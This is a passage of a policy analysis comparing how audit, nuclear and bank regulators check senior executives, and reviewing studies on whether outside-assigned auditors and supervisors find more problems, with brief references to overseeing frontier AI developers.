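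At a public meeting in April 2026, PCAOB Chairman Logothetis recalled that firms work out which of their riskier clients the PCAOB might choose and "send an army of people out there to review their workpapers" (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*). The practice is legal, and the extra review may well improve those audits if it takes place before the firm signs its opinion. But it also makes the audits picked for risk look better than the firm's other difficult audits. Audits picked at random are harder to prepare for, though there are only 12 at each large firm.

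### Starting from the firm's own assessment

Logothetis wants inspections to begin with a firm's quality control instead of a set of individual audits. They would be based on QC 1000, a standard the PCAOB adopted in May 2024 that takes effect on December 15, 2026. It requires each firm to identify the risks to the quality of its audits and design policies and procedures to guard against them (PCAOB, 2024). Firms must also evaluate their quality control systems every year and report to the PCAOB on a nonpublic form.

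In his remarks on the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment*, Logothetis argued that faults in individual audits often result from problems across the firm, such as too few staff, poor training or weak supervision. Inspecting for these problems would let the PCAOB hold a firm's leaders responsible for the conditions they create. He hopes to test the approach in 2027 and use it fully in 2028.

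He has also compared the PCAOB with the Federal Aviation Administration, which he said looks at an airline's maintenance records and internal processes instead of picking 30 or 55 aircraft to check. His main example is Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Its technical experts gave the partner in charge the right answer on Enron's accounting, but the firm let partners make the final decision, and the partner ignored the experts.

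A rule that lets partners overrule experts puts every client at risk, and an inspector reading 64 files might notice only some of its effects. But a firm can have an excellent rule that its partners ignore, and an inspector can find that out only by reading the files. Under the staff slides, the PCAOB would keep the reviews of individual audits that the law requires, and Logothetis has said that it might review more audits than it does now.

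The harder problem is that inspectors start from the firm's own assessment of its clients' risks, which Logothetis called "a roadmap" to the risky ones. If firms know this, they can predict much of the selection without stealing a list, and they have a reason to rank a troublesome client as safe. Logothetis said inspectors would challenge the firm's rankings using their own knowledge of each industry. Bank examiners similarly plan an examination from the bank's questionnaire, which works only if they have enough outside information to notice a misleading answer.

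The slides show how a firm's view of itself could also influence how closely the PCAOB looks at it. They sort firms by risk, and for a large firm they suggest the following:

| | Lower-risk firm | Higher-risk firm |
|---|---|---|
| Audits described as "random, traditional" | 10 to 25 | 25 to 60 |
| Further risk-based picks | Yes, number not given | Yes, number not given |
| Relying on the firm's own tests of its quality control | Allowed, if inspectors repeat some of them | Not allowed |

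The staff would choose a firm's column based partly on the result of its own annual evaluation, so a firm that grades itself generously could get a lighter inspection, in which inspectors rely partly on its own tests. Another slide includes the question "Is independent testing necessary?" The staff would also weigh evidence that the firm doesn't control, including restatements, past inspections and reports by short sellers (investors who bet that a company's shares will fall). If the 10 to 25 audits really are random, most large firms would have more audits picked at random than the current 12, and the results would better represent their work as a whole.

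The board has not adopted any of this and, according to the slides, had no part in preparing them. The staff wrote them for the Inspections Modernization Council, a group of outside advisers that the PCAOB set up in May 2026. The PCAOB invited people from audit firms to apply to join, according to Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB works to form Inspections Modernization Council*. Such people know firsthand how firms prepare for inspections, but they also have an interest in easier inspections.

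In September 2026 the board voted to remove a safeguard that would have been useful under the new approach. The original QC 1000 required firms with more than 100 public-company clients to have at least one person from outside the firm oversee their quality control, as Resourceful Finance Pro's *Auditors Face New Quality Control Standard* explains. The vote to drop this requirement was unanimous and followed complaints from firms about the standard's cost, according to Ho's *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*. The change still needed the SEC's approval at the time. Without outside oversight, a firm's leaders would have more control over the evaluation that inspectors are to start from.

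The staff also suggest replacing Parts I.A, I.B and I.C with a severity scale. Only the worst cases would count as an "audit failure", and some cases now in Part I.A would move down to "improvement required". This would tell readers more about how bad each deficiency was. But the new rates would not be comparable with those for 2023 to 2025, so it would be harder to tell whether the fall in 2025 lasted.

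## How each regime checks the people at the top

Managers usually receive an inspection's findings, promise corrections and answer for the deadlines. This works when a junior employee has been careless, but it works badly when the managers caused the problem or want to hide it. The three US regimes prepare for that possibility in different ways.

### The insider at a nuclear plant

The NRC's design basis threat includes attackers who work at the plant. The federal regulation *Purpose and scope* (10 CFR 73.1) lists outside attackers helped by a knowledgeable insider, who may pass them information, disable alarms or join the attack. It also lists "An internal threat" as a separate item.

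Until 2007 that item described an insider, "including an employee (in any position)", which plainly covered the chief executive. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat*, the agency shortened the wording because the old version described a single individual and it wanted flexibility in defining the threat. The new text can cover several insiders, and nothing in it excludes senior ones. But the details are in restricted documents, so the public can't tell whether a plant has to plan for an insider threat from a senior executive.

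Nuclear power plants screen people based on their access, not their rank. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, the company must screen anyone it allows into the protected parts of the plant without an escort, and anyone whose job lets them affect safety or security electronically, including remotely. The screening covers past jobs, credit, criminal record and reputation, and includes a psychological assessment. Afterwards, colleagues must report troubling behavior.

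A site vice president who walks around the plant without an escort therefore goes through the same basic checks as a welder. A chief executive who works at headquarters and visits with an escort generally doesn't have to, unless the job includes electronic access of that kind.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* also requires an insider mitigation program, under which the company must keep monitoring people with unescorted access and limit the damage any of them could do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide to this duty, *Insider Mitigation Program* (2022), warns that insiders can use their "access rights, authority, and knowledge" to get around protections, which is close to a definition of management override.

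Nuclear plants must keep two people in sight of each other in the most sensitive areas only when they have credible information about a threat. Lyman (2013), in *The NRC and Nuclear Terrorism*, criticized the NRC's approach to insiders, including its use of this two-person rule.

A "reviewing official" who works for the company decides whether to grant or withdraw access. This official also undergoes the checks. A manager who receives a report about a colleague must promptly pass it on. Even so, an official who bars the site vice president acts against someone who may influence the official's career. The NRC inspects the program but leaves individual decisions to the company.

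*Modernizing Security Requirements*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in June 2026, would loosen some of these rules. Companies would no longer have to repeat credit checks on people who keep their access, and they would audit their own access programs every 36 months instead of every 24. They could also skip the annual supervisory review of anyone whose supervisor sees them often enough to judge their reliability. The NRC argues that repeat credit checks add little because criminal record updates and observation by colleagues are better at revealing problems. A site vice president whose boss works in another city would probably still need the annual review.

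The full package of proposed changes, which covers much more than insiders, would save the nuclear industry an estimated $557 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) says the package's clear objective is to save owners money. The comment period closed on July 27, 2026.

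### Executives who mislead the NRC

Screening does little about an executive who never operates equipment but orders a repair postponed and lets the NRC believe it was done. The federal rule *Deliberate misconduct* (10 CFR 50.5) forbids any employee of a plant's owner to do something that he or she knows would put the owner in violation of NRC requirements, or to knowingly give the NRC information that is incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters. The NRC can take enforcement action against the person as well as the company, and the rule makes no exception for rank. Its wording may not cover an outside director or an executive employed by a parent company.

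The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the rule in 1991 after people who did not hold NRC licenses had falsified records or lied to the agency. Before that, it could order a company to remove someone from nuclear work, but the NRC explained that such an order affected the individual only indirectly.

The rule requires knowledge, and senior people can often arrange not to know. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission once proposed to cover "deliberate ignorance" too, but dropped the idea in *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), agreeing with commenters who thought the concept too subjective. Requiring knowledge protects an honest manager who missed an email, but it also helps an executive who tells subordinates to keep bad news out of writing.

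The rules therefore apply to executives, but federal prosecutors charged no senior executive over Davis-Besse, where the company had misled the NRC about the corroding reactor lid. They charged an engineer, an engineering manager and an outside consultant over the false statements, and juries convicted the first two. The prosecutors may have had no evidence against a senior executive, but people at the top seldom write the company's letters to a regulator.

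### Every auditor has to suspect the managers

Of the three regimes, auditing most openly requires suspicion of the people at the top. AS 2401, the PCAOB's standard on fraud, notes that managers are unusually well placed to commit it because they can alter the accounts directly or tell someone else to. Auditors must therefore test for management override in every audit, no matter how honest the managers seem or how well the auditor knows them. The standard names three kinds of test.

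The first concerns journal entries, the individual records that make up a company's books. The auditor finds out how the company makes entries and who can make them, asks accounting staff about unusual activity, and then checks a selection of entries against supporting documents. Warning signs include a round number, a rarely used account, an end-of-quarter entry with no explanation, and an entry by someone who doesn't normally make them.

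The second concerns estimates, such as how many customers won't pay their bills. Each estimate may be defensible alone, so the auditor considers whether they all favor management's interests. The auditor also compares last year's estimates with what happened. If a company has underestimated its bad debts three years in a row, its managers may be poor forecasters or may be inflating profits.

The third test covers significant transactions that are unusual for the company in their size, timing or nature. The auditor asks whether the business purpose, or the lack of one, suggests fraud. This should catch, for example, a large sale in the last week of December to a company that a director secretly owns.

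WorldCom, a telephone company that collapsed in 2002, shows why journal entries come first. Its senior finance executives had employees make entries, without proper support, that moved billions of dollars of ordinary running costs into accounts for long-term assets. This made the company look profitable. WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered the entries after the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed them. A later investigation for WorldCom's board found that the company had refused Andersen's requests for access to its computerized ledger. Tests of journal entries are of little use if management can decide which entries the auditor sees.

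An auditor who finds fraud by senior managers must take it directly to the audit committee. If the auditor concludes that an illegal act has materially affected the accounts and that the company isn't dealing with it properly, federal law can require a report to the SEC. In a SOC 2 examination, by contrast, an accountant's suspicions normally stay inside the company.

The tests look for material misstatements in the accounts, so an executive who copies a secret design or spies on employees could pass all of them. They also apply to the client's managers, not the audit firm's partners. PCAOB inspectors examine how those partners run the firm, but no comparable list of tests requires inspectors to assume that the partners have had files altered, as senior partners at KPMG did.

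The PCAOB can fine audit partners and bar them from working for the firms it regulates, but it has no such power over the client's executives. The SEC can fine those executives and ask a court to ban them from serving as officers or directors of any public company.

### A grade for bank managers

Bank examiners grade management as one of the six components of a bank's CAMELS rating: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They score each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5. To score management, they consider how well the board and executives oversee the bank, its controls and audits, and its compliance with the law. The results of an IT examination can also influence this score.

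*What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, explains how a poor grade can restrict a bank's parent company. A bank needs a rating of 2 or better both for Management and overall to count as "well managed". Otherwise, its parent company may be unable to use its full powers to enter new financial businesses or buy other companies.

Most of the Management rating is about competence, but two factors address the abuse of power. Examiners consider whether one person dominates the board and the other managers, and whether insiders are using the bank to enrich themselves. A bank with excellent profits can still lose marks if nobody dares contradict its founder.

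Separate rules restrict loans to insiders whether or not examiners have found a problem. Under the Federal Reserve's Regulation O, a bank may generally lend to its directors, executive officers and main shareholders only on the terms it offers comparable outsiders. The board must approve larger loans in advance, and the borrower must stay out of the decision. The regulation also caps the total lent to all insiders. These limits apply to every insider because Congress and the Federal Reserve assumed that even respectable people will be tempted.

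The agencies can also fine bank officers and remove them. Section 1818(e) of title 12 of the U.S. Code sets a test with three parts for removal:

- The person broke the law, engaged in an unsafe or unsound practice, or breached a duty to the bank.
- The bank or its depositors suffered or probably would suffer harm, or the person gained from the conduct.
- The conduct involved personal dishonesty, or a willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

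An officer who is removed is normally also banned from the rest of the banking industry. The officer can demand a hearing, and many cases end in a settlement. The OCC and the FDIC narrowed the meaning of "unsafe or unsound practice" in their 2026 rule, which may make it harder to remove officers on that ground, but dishonest officers have usually also broken a law or breached a duty.

### What the OCC knew about Wells Fargo

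The OCC had these powers throughout the years when Wells Fargo employees opened accounts that customers hadn't requested. The OCC's review of its own supervision, published in April 2017, found that by January 2010 its examiners already knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the bank's sales incentives.

The lead examiner raised the number of complaints with Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the retail bank. She said it was high because the bank's culture encouraged people to complain, and that the bank investigated valid complaints and dealt with them. Her explanation was plausible, but she was the executive with the most to lose from a different one. The review found no record that examiners had looked for the cause of the complaints or made the bank do so. It concluded that the OCC had missed several chances to act and that its supervision had been neither timely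 nor effective.

The Los Angeles Times reported on the pressure to open accounts in December 2013. In 2015 examiners issued formal findings of problems the bank had to correct, and in September 2016 the OCC fined the bank $35 million. John Stumpf, the chief executive, resigned the following month. In January 2020, ten years after the OCC's examiner spoke with Tolstedt, Stumpf agreed to pay the agency a $17.5 million penalty and accept a lifetime ban from banking.

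In 2023 Tolstedt, the executive who ran the business under examination, pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and accepted a $17 million penalty and a ban. In 2015 she had helped prepare a memo that she knew would go to the OCC. It left out how many employees had been dismissed or had resigned over sales misconduct, and it did not disclose that the retail bank was investigating only a very small share of the employees whose activity it had flagged. The OCC therefore received a misleading account even though it had unlimited legal access.

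### Employees who report their superiors

Lower-level employees made the complaints at Wells Fargo, and a partner outside the scheme gave the warning at KPMG. People near the top are hard to observe from outside, so examiners depend on employees who are willing to speak. All three regimes give those employees some legal protection.

A nuclear plant's owner may not punish employees for raising safety concerns with the NRC or their own managers, or make them sign agreements that stop them from talking to the NRC. The NRC can penalize the owner for retaliation, and the employee can seek reinstatement and back pay through the Department of Labor. Employees of public companies have similar protection when they report suspected fraud, and the audit committee must give them a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting. The statute for bank employees is narrower because it protects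 those who inform a federal banking agency or the Attorney General, but not those who tell only their managers. Employees of listed banks can also use the public company rules.

A legal remedy for a dismissed whistleblower can take years. Wells Fargo dismissed a manager in 2010 after he reported suspected fraud by two bankers he supervised. In 2017 the Labor Department ordered the bank to reinstate him and pay him about $5.4 million, an order the bank disputed. Colleagues who saw him leave would have had little reason to expect such an order.

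### The proposal to make the Management rating count for less

In May 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which federal and state banking agencies coordinate their standards, proposed the first major revision of CAMELS in 30 years. The proposal would delete the instruction that examiners give the Management rating "special consideration" when they set a bank's overall rating. A bank would generally get a 3 or worse for Management only if weak risk management had created a "material financial risk", though examiners could still give such a rating for unreliable reporting, a failure to safeguard assets or significant violations of law.

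The council would also drop some of the factors that examiners consider, including how well managers respond to recommendations from auditors and supervisors. Findings from IT examinations would affect the rating only if they affected the bank's overall financial condition, posed a material financial risk or reflected significant lawbreaking. Examiners would still consider dominant individuals and self-dealing, though the council asks how much weight they should give to dominant individuals.

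The proposal's supporters have some good arguments. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council studied ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that Management had been the most influential component, especially in recent years. Banks complain that an examiner can mark them down for paperwork when their finances are sound. They also say that one weakness can count several times, because examiners judge management's abilities under the other components too. Research cited by the council found that downgraded banks increased their lending much more slowly. According to Debevoise, Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, thinks the proposal doesn't go far enough. He wants no single component to have a disproportionate effect on the overall rating unless there are extenuating circumstances.

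The council concedes that managers may neglect controls that no longer affect their rating, a concern critics also raised about the 2026 rule on MRAs. It also cites research showing that the present ratings predict bank failures better than balance sheets alone. It expects these drawbacks to be modest. Debevoise notes that the proposal doesn't define "material financial risk", so examiners and banks will probably argue about the term for years.

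Dropping responsiveness to supervisors is the hardest part to defend. When a board leaves findings open, as Silicon Valley Bank's did, examiners learn something useful about it before any loss appears. Supporters could reply that a bank will still face consequences for ignoring an important finding once the underlying weakness becomes a material risk, but by then the warning is much less useful.

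The fees from Wells Fargo's unauthorized accounts were too small on their own to pose a material risk to the bank. The bank and its parent later paid $3 billion to settle federal investigations. Under the proposal, an examiner who wanted to give management a lower rating in 2010 would have had to argue that the bank was in significant violation of the law, which nobody had yet established.

The revision was still a proposal when comments closed on August 17, 2026. Once the council settles on a final version, each agency will have to implement it in its own supervision.

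### Three separate powers

A regime can have strong powers over executives and still be easy for them to fool. It helps to ask separately whether it assesses managers' competence, assumes they may deceive, and can act against them personally.

| People at the top | Assesses their competence | Assumes they may deceive | Can act against them personally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank executives | Yes, through the Management rating | Partly, through limits on insider loans and attention to dominance and self-dealing | Yes, by fines, removal and industry bans |
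| Nuclear plant executives | Indirectly, from the plant's performance | Partly, by screening those with access to the plant or its systems | Yes, for deliberate misconduct |
| Executives of an audited company | Only as far as it affects the accounts | Yes, through override tests in every audit | Not the PCAOB, but the SEC can |
| Leaders of an audit firm | Yes, by inspecting quality control | No equivalent tests | Yes, by PCAOB fines and bars |

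In January 2010 the OCC could grade Tolstedt's management and, with enough evidence, seek to ban her from banking. But it had no rule like AS 2401 requiring the examiner to check her explanation against the complaint files, however convincing she sounded.

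## Whether outside assignment and scoping change what is found

At Wells Fargo and Davis-Besse, outside examiners missed problems they had the authority to examine. Neither these two cases nor a fall in reactor shutdowns shows whether outside examination usually works. To find out, researchers need to compare similar organizations, or one organization at different times, where little differs except who does the checking. They have found a few such comparisons, mostly by luck.

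Reducing management's control over an audit can mean having an outsider assign the auditor, pay the auditor, re-check the auditor's work or set the scope. Evidence for one of these changes is not necessarily evidence for the others.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there that are likely to pollute heavily have had to send the pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about three days a year to sample wastewater and chimney gases. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably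 skipping many of the samples.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. They randomly picked 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
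- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, on unannounced visits soon after the auditor's.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust) in chimney gas, with most readings just below it. Of the engineers' readings, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. Under the new system the gap was about 5 points.

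Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant it had been assigned than at one that had hired it. The result therefore can't be due to more honest firms volunteering for the new system.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The improvement was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues point to how the regulator punished plants. It seldom threatened closure or cut off electricity when a plant was slightly over a limit, but it did one or the other more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. Plants therefore changed their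 behavior in response to honest reports mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

The size of the fall in pollution depends partly on extreme readings from a few plants under the old system. Capping those readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons for thinking the readings were genuine. Some false reporting also continued under the new system. Auditors reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

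The sample was too small to test the four parts of the new system separately. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the main result. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors they checked. The researchers estimated the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

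In the experiment, regulations fixed the list of pollutants and the format of the report for both groups, so the scope of the audits didn't change. If a plant was dumping a chemical that wasn't on the list, even an honest auditor's report would not have shown it.

### When the regulator can't choose where to look

A companion experiment in Gujarat came closer to the question of scope because it changed how the regulator sent its own inspectors to plants. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) doubled the inspection rate at one group of plants, but the regulator had to assign the extra visits at random instead of using its judgment. Compliance rose only slightly.

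This result suggests that more inspection does not always help. The researchers explain it by saying that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to go, it visited half the plants less than once a year, but it might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as a normal one, because random visits were less likely to reach an extreme polluter.

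The threefold figure comes from a simulation based on the experiment, so it depends on a model of how plants and the regulator behave. Still, it is good evidence for letting a supervisor decide where to look, even though this regulator had poor information about pollution. Random picks, such as the 12 audits the PCAOB picks at random at each large firm, can instead show how common a problem is.

But the regulator chose only which plants to visit, not what to examine inside them, and its choices were compared with a lottery rather than with a list drawn up by the plants' managers.

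### The same bank under two examiners

A 1994 US law meant to cut paperwork led state and federal examiners to alternate at many state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months. The timetable didn't depend on a bank's condition, so federal examiners were no more likely than state ones to arrive in a bad year. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the CAMELS ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

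Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners. They made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of those that lowered a bank's rating to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so they partly undid the federal downgrades. The gap was widest for the Management rating, which probably leaves examiners the most room for judgment.

Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits under federal examiners, though these effects were modest. Some banks seem to have begun adjusting their accounts before the federal examiners arrived. If so, the ratings probably understate how much tougher the federal examiners were.

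The state examiners seem to have been lenient mainly out of concern for the local economy. They were more lenient where unemployment was high and where their agencies lacked money and skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. States with relatively lenient examiners had more bank failures, but this evidence is weaker because states differ in many other ways.

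The study shows that two outside examiners can give the same bank different grades on the same scale. It can't show whether either would find more than an auditor hired by the bank, because both kinds of examiner were public officials with legal access. The rotation also covered only banks that started with a rating of 1 or 2, and it mostly left out the largest banks.

### What happened when the supervisors left

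In September 1983 the regional body that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas. The stated reason was better air connections. Thrifts mainly made home loans. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned rather than relocate, which left two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts.

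Kandrac and Schlusche compared these thrifts with thrifts elsewhere in the country that operated under the same rules (*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, 2018). The thrifts that had lost their supervisors moved into riskier property investments, such as construction loans. By the end of 1985, the share of their assets in such investments had risen by about 7 percentage points relative to the others. That was a large increase for an industry whose capital averaged about 3.5% of assets, because even modest losses could make a thrift insolvent.

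The result hardly changes when the researchers leave out Texas, whose property boom is the obvious alternative explanation. Similar commercial banks in the region, which had a different supervisor, didn't show the same pattern. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), reports that the affected thrifts were also more likely to fail. Their failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

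In early 1986, other regions agreed to send 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week review. The thrifts' extra risk-taking stopped growing when the examiners and supervisors arrived. Largely because of what they found, officials sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department. That count is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring serious wrongdoing. But a referral is only a suspicion, and Kandrac and Schlusche mention the number to show how thin supervision had become, not to measure crime.

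Adding staff doesn't always make such a clear difference. Kandrac and Schlusche note that Agarwal and his colleagues found no link between the number of examiners and how lenient they were. Both results could be right if adding supervisors matters much more when there are almost none than when there are already enough.

The thrifts also had two kinds of overseer. Examiners checked the books for technical breaches and weren't allowed to judge what a thrift's loans were worth. Supervisors could question the loans, the managers and anything else that looked unsafe. Most of the sudden departures were among the supervisors, which might suggest that their freedom to set their own scope had restrained the thrifts. But the study can't separate the effect of losing that discretion from the effect of losing staff, because examinations per thrift also fell by 28% and many shrank to visits of less than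 a day.

### Surprise visits and distant supervisors

In Italy, the selection of banks for surprise inspections was close to random. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020) found that inspected banks were more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing, which meant admitting that borrowers were not repaying as they should. Uninspected banks were apparently hiding losses and continuing to lend to weak companies. Lending fell for a while after the reclassifications, which hurt some borrowers, but the researchers conclude that the wider economy gained.

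According to *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, US banks that received more attention from supervisors because of their rank had less risky loans and were less volatile than similar banks, but didn't grow more slowly or earn less.

Supervision also seems to work better when the supervisor is nearby. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* reports that after a US regulator closed field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks. Shin's *The Effect of Off-Site Examination* studies the switch to remote examinations during the COVID-19 pandemic and finds that banks far from a supervisor's office took on more risk than those close to one. Both findings are a reason for caution about the NRC's plan to do some inspections remotely, though plant managers may not respond as bankers do.

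However, supervisors don't always have to visit. Brazil's central bank uses software to look for problems in banks' data. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, in *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, found that when the central bank followed up on these problems, banks revealed inconsistencies in their reported credit risk and lent less freely to weak companies.

*On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* studies whether inspections discourage banks from refinancing "zombie" firms, which survive only because lenders keep supporting them. It is unusual because it covers two inspection programs with different scopes. The first, in mid-2012, covered loans to construction and real estate companies, and the second, a year later, covered every sector. Comparing the two programs couldn't show whether outsiders choose a better scope than managers do, because supervisors set the scope both times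 and the economy may have changed in between.

### Auditors within the PCAOB's reach

Every US firm that audits public companies is open to PCAOB inspection, so researchers have no exempt US firms for comparison. Lamoreaux (2016) instead studied auditors of foreign companies registered with the SEC. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect these auditors too, but some governments wouldn't let its inspectors in. The auditors it could inspect reported more material weaknesses (serious flaws in a client's financial controls) than those it couldn't, and issued more going-concern opinions, which warn that a client may not survive. Their clients also appeared to manipulate earnings less.

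This is an association, and countries that keep out foreign inspectors may have weaker auditing for other reasons. The going-concern result is also hard to interpret, because auditors may sometimes issue the warning to protect themselves instead of doing more work. Aobdia's *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, which uses PCAOB inspection data, shows that audits with going-concern opinions were more likely to have deficiencies. The other two results don't have this problem.

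*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) is the closest thing to a study of changed scope. From 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to focus on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on clients' internal controls. Adverse opinions had been declining, and the SEC suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses.

The audit firms that inspectors criticized most became stricter afterward. DeFond and Lennox estimate that a client's chance of then receiving an adverse opinion on its controls was 2.0% at a firm with few deficiencies of this kind (the 10th percentile) and 5.2% at a firm with many (the 90th). Clients that were misstating their accounts at the time became more likely to receive an adverse opinion, so the firms weren't simply issuing them to be safe. Fees also rose, though the increase was clear only at the larger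 firms that the PCAOB inspects every year.

The supervisor chose this subject, and neither the audit firms nor their clients could remove it. But the new focus applied to the whole industry at once, so no comparison group kept the old one. In effect, the study compares firms that received more criticism with firms that received less. The inspectors hadn't chosen the audits at random, and their reports criticized firms for doing too little work to find weaknesses or judge how serious they were, not for failing to report known weaknesses.

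Inspections don't always have this effect. DeFond and Lennox cite a 2011 study by Gramling and colleagues of smaller firms that inspectors had criticized for their work on going-concern opinions. The study found no significant link between the criticism and the opinions those firms issued later, perhaps because such criticism was rare. DeFond and Lennox also cite research that found US auditors didn't lose a significant share of the market after unfavorable inspection reports.

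If clients don't punish a bad report, the pressure on audit firms must come mostly from the PCAOB, and that pressure may now be weaker. Kramer's article on CLS Blue Sky Blog describes cuts to the PCAOB's staff and resources and quotes a major law firm's view that there has never been a better time for audit firms to challenge findings. Estimates from 2010 to 2013 may therefore overstate the effect of inspections today.

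### Which change each study tests

| Study | What differed | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues, on audits | Random assignment, central payment, repeat readings and later a bonus | Who assigns, who pays and who re-checks, only as a package |
| Duflo and colleagues, on inspections | Extra visits, assigned at random | The amount of inspection and who chooses the plants |
| Agarwal and colleagues | A state or a federal examiner | Which public examiner is assigned |
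| Kandrac and Schlusche | The sudden loss of most supervisors | How much outside supervision there is |
| Passalacqua and colleagues | A surprise inspection or none | Whether an outsider re-checks the bank's figures |
| Lamoreaux | Whether the PCAOB could inspect the auditor | Whether an outsider can re-check the auditor |
| DeFond and Lennox | More or less criticism on a subject the PCAOB chose | How auditors respond to a re-check |

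None of these studies compares a scope set by management with one set by an outsider while keeping the auditor, the fee and the right of access the same. Researchers could run such an experiment by assigning auditors to 200 companies, letting managers set the scope at half of them and a regulator set it at the other half, and counting the serious problems found in each group.

The scope of an audit limits what it can find, because the auditor can't test systems outside it. It is harder to tell whether outsiders choose better scopes in practice. Managers usually know more about where the problems are, but a supervisor has less reason to avoid them. The 2018 Gujarat study shows that a poorly informed regulator can do better than random selection, but not that it can do better than a well-informed manager who is trying to be honest.

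### Executives and rare disasters

None of the studies measures whether outside examiners catch more wrongdoing by top executives. The studies' methods work best when someone can check the facts again after the auditor. In Gujarat, the engineers could take another reading at the same chimney about ten days later. But if an executive copies a file and has the log changed, a second examiner who reads the same log will make the same mistake as the first. The large improvement in Gujarat therefore can't serve as an estimate for this kind of misconduct.

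Researchers would also have trouble scoring the results. They could count the executives each kind of examiner caught in misconduct, but not those both kinds missed. If outside examiners caught more, they might be better at detecting misconduct, or the companies they examined might have had more of it.

Rare disasters raise a different problem, because too few occur to show whether outside inspection helps. Bank failures were common enough in the 1980s for researchers to compare groups of thrifts. Suppose instead that a type of plant averages one disaster in every 1,000 years of operation, and that outside inspection would halve the risk. If researchers followed 100 plants with outside inspection and 100 without for ten years, they would expect 0.5 disasters in the first group and one in the second. Even after 200 years, the expected totals would be 10 and 20, a difference that could still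 be due to chance.

Researchers therefore have to count smaller failures and near misses, and assume that whatever reduces those also reduces disasters. That may be true of worn pumps, which cause many small problems before a large one, but it is less likely to be true of a senior insider who does nothing wrong before stealing something. There are also too few frontier AI developers for an experiment like the one in Gujarat.

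## Who controls the supervisor

When a public authority sets the scope of an examination, a company's managers can no longer leave out a system they don't want examined, but the authority can. Its examiners may go easy on an industry they hope to work in, and politicians may tell it what to ignore. The authority may also use what it learns for purposes unrelated to safety.

### Examiners who side with the industry

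Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator acts in the interest of the industry it oversees instead of the public. One cause is the gap between government and industry pay. The ordinary federal pay scale stopped just below $200,000 a year in 2026. Congress lets the banking agencies exceed that limit, but a good examiner can often earn even more at a bank. Someone examining AI developers would face a much larger temptation, since leading AI researchers can earn millions.

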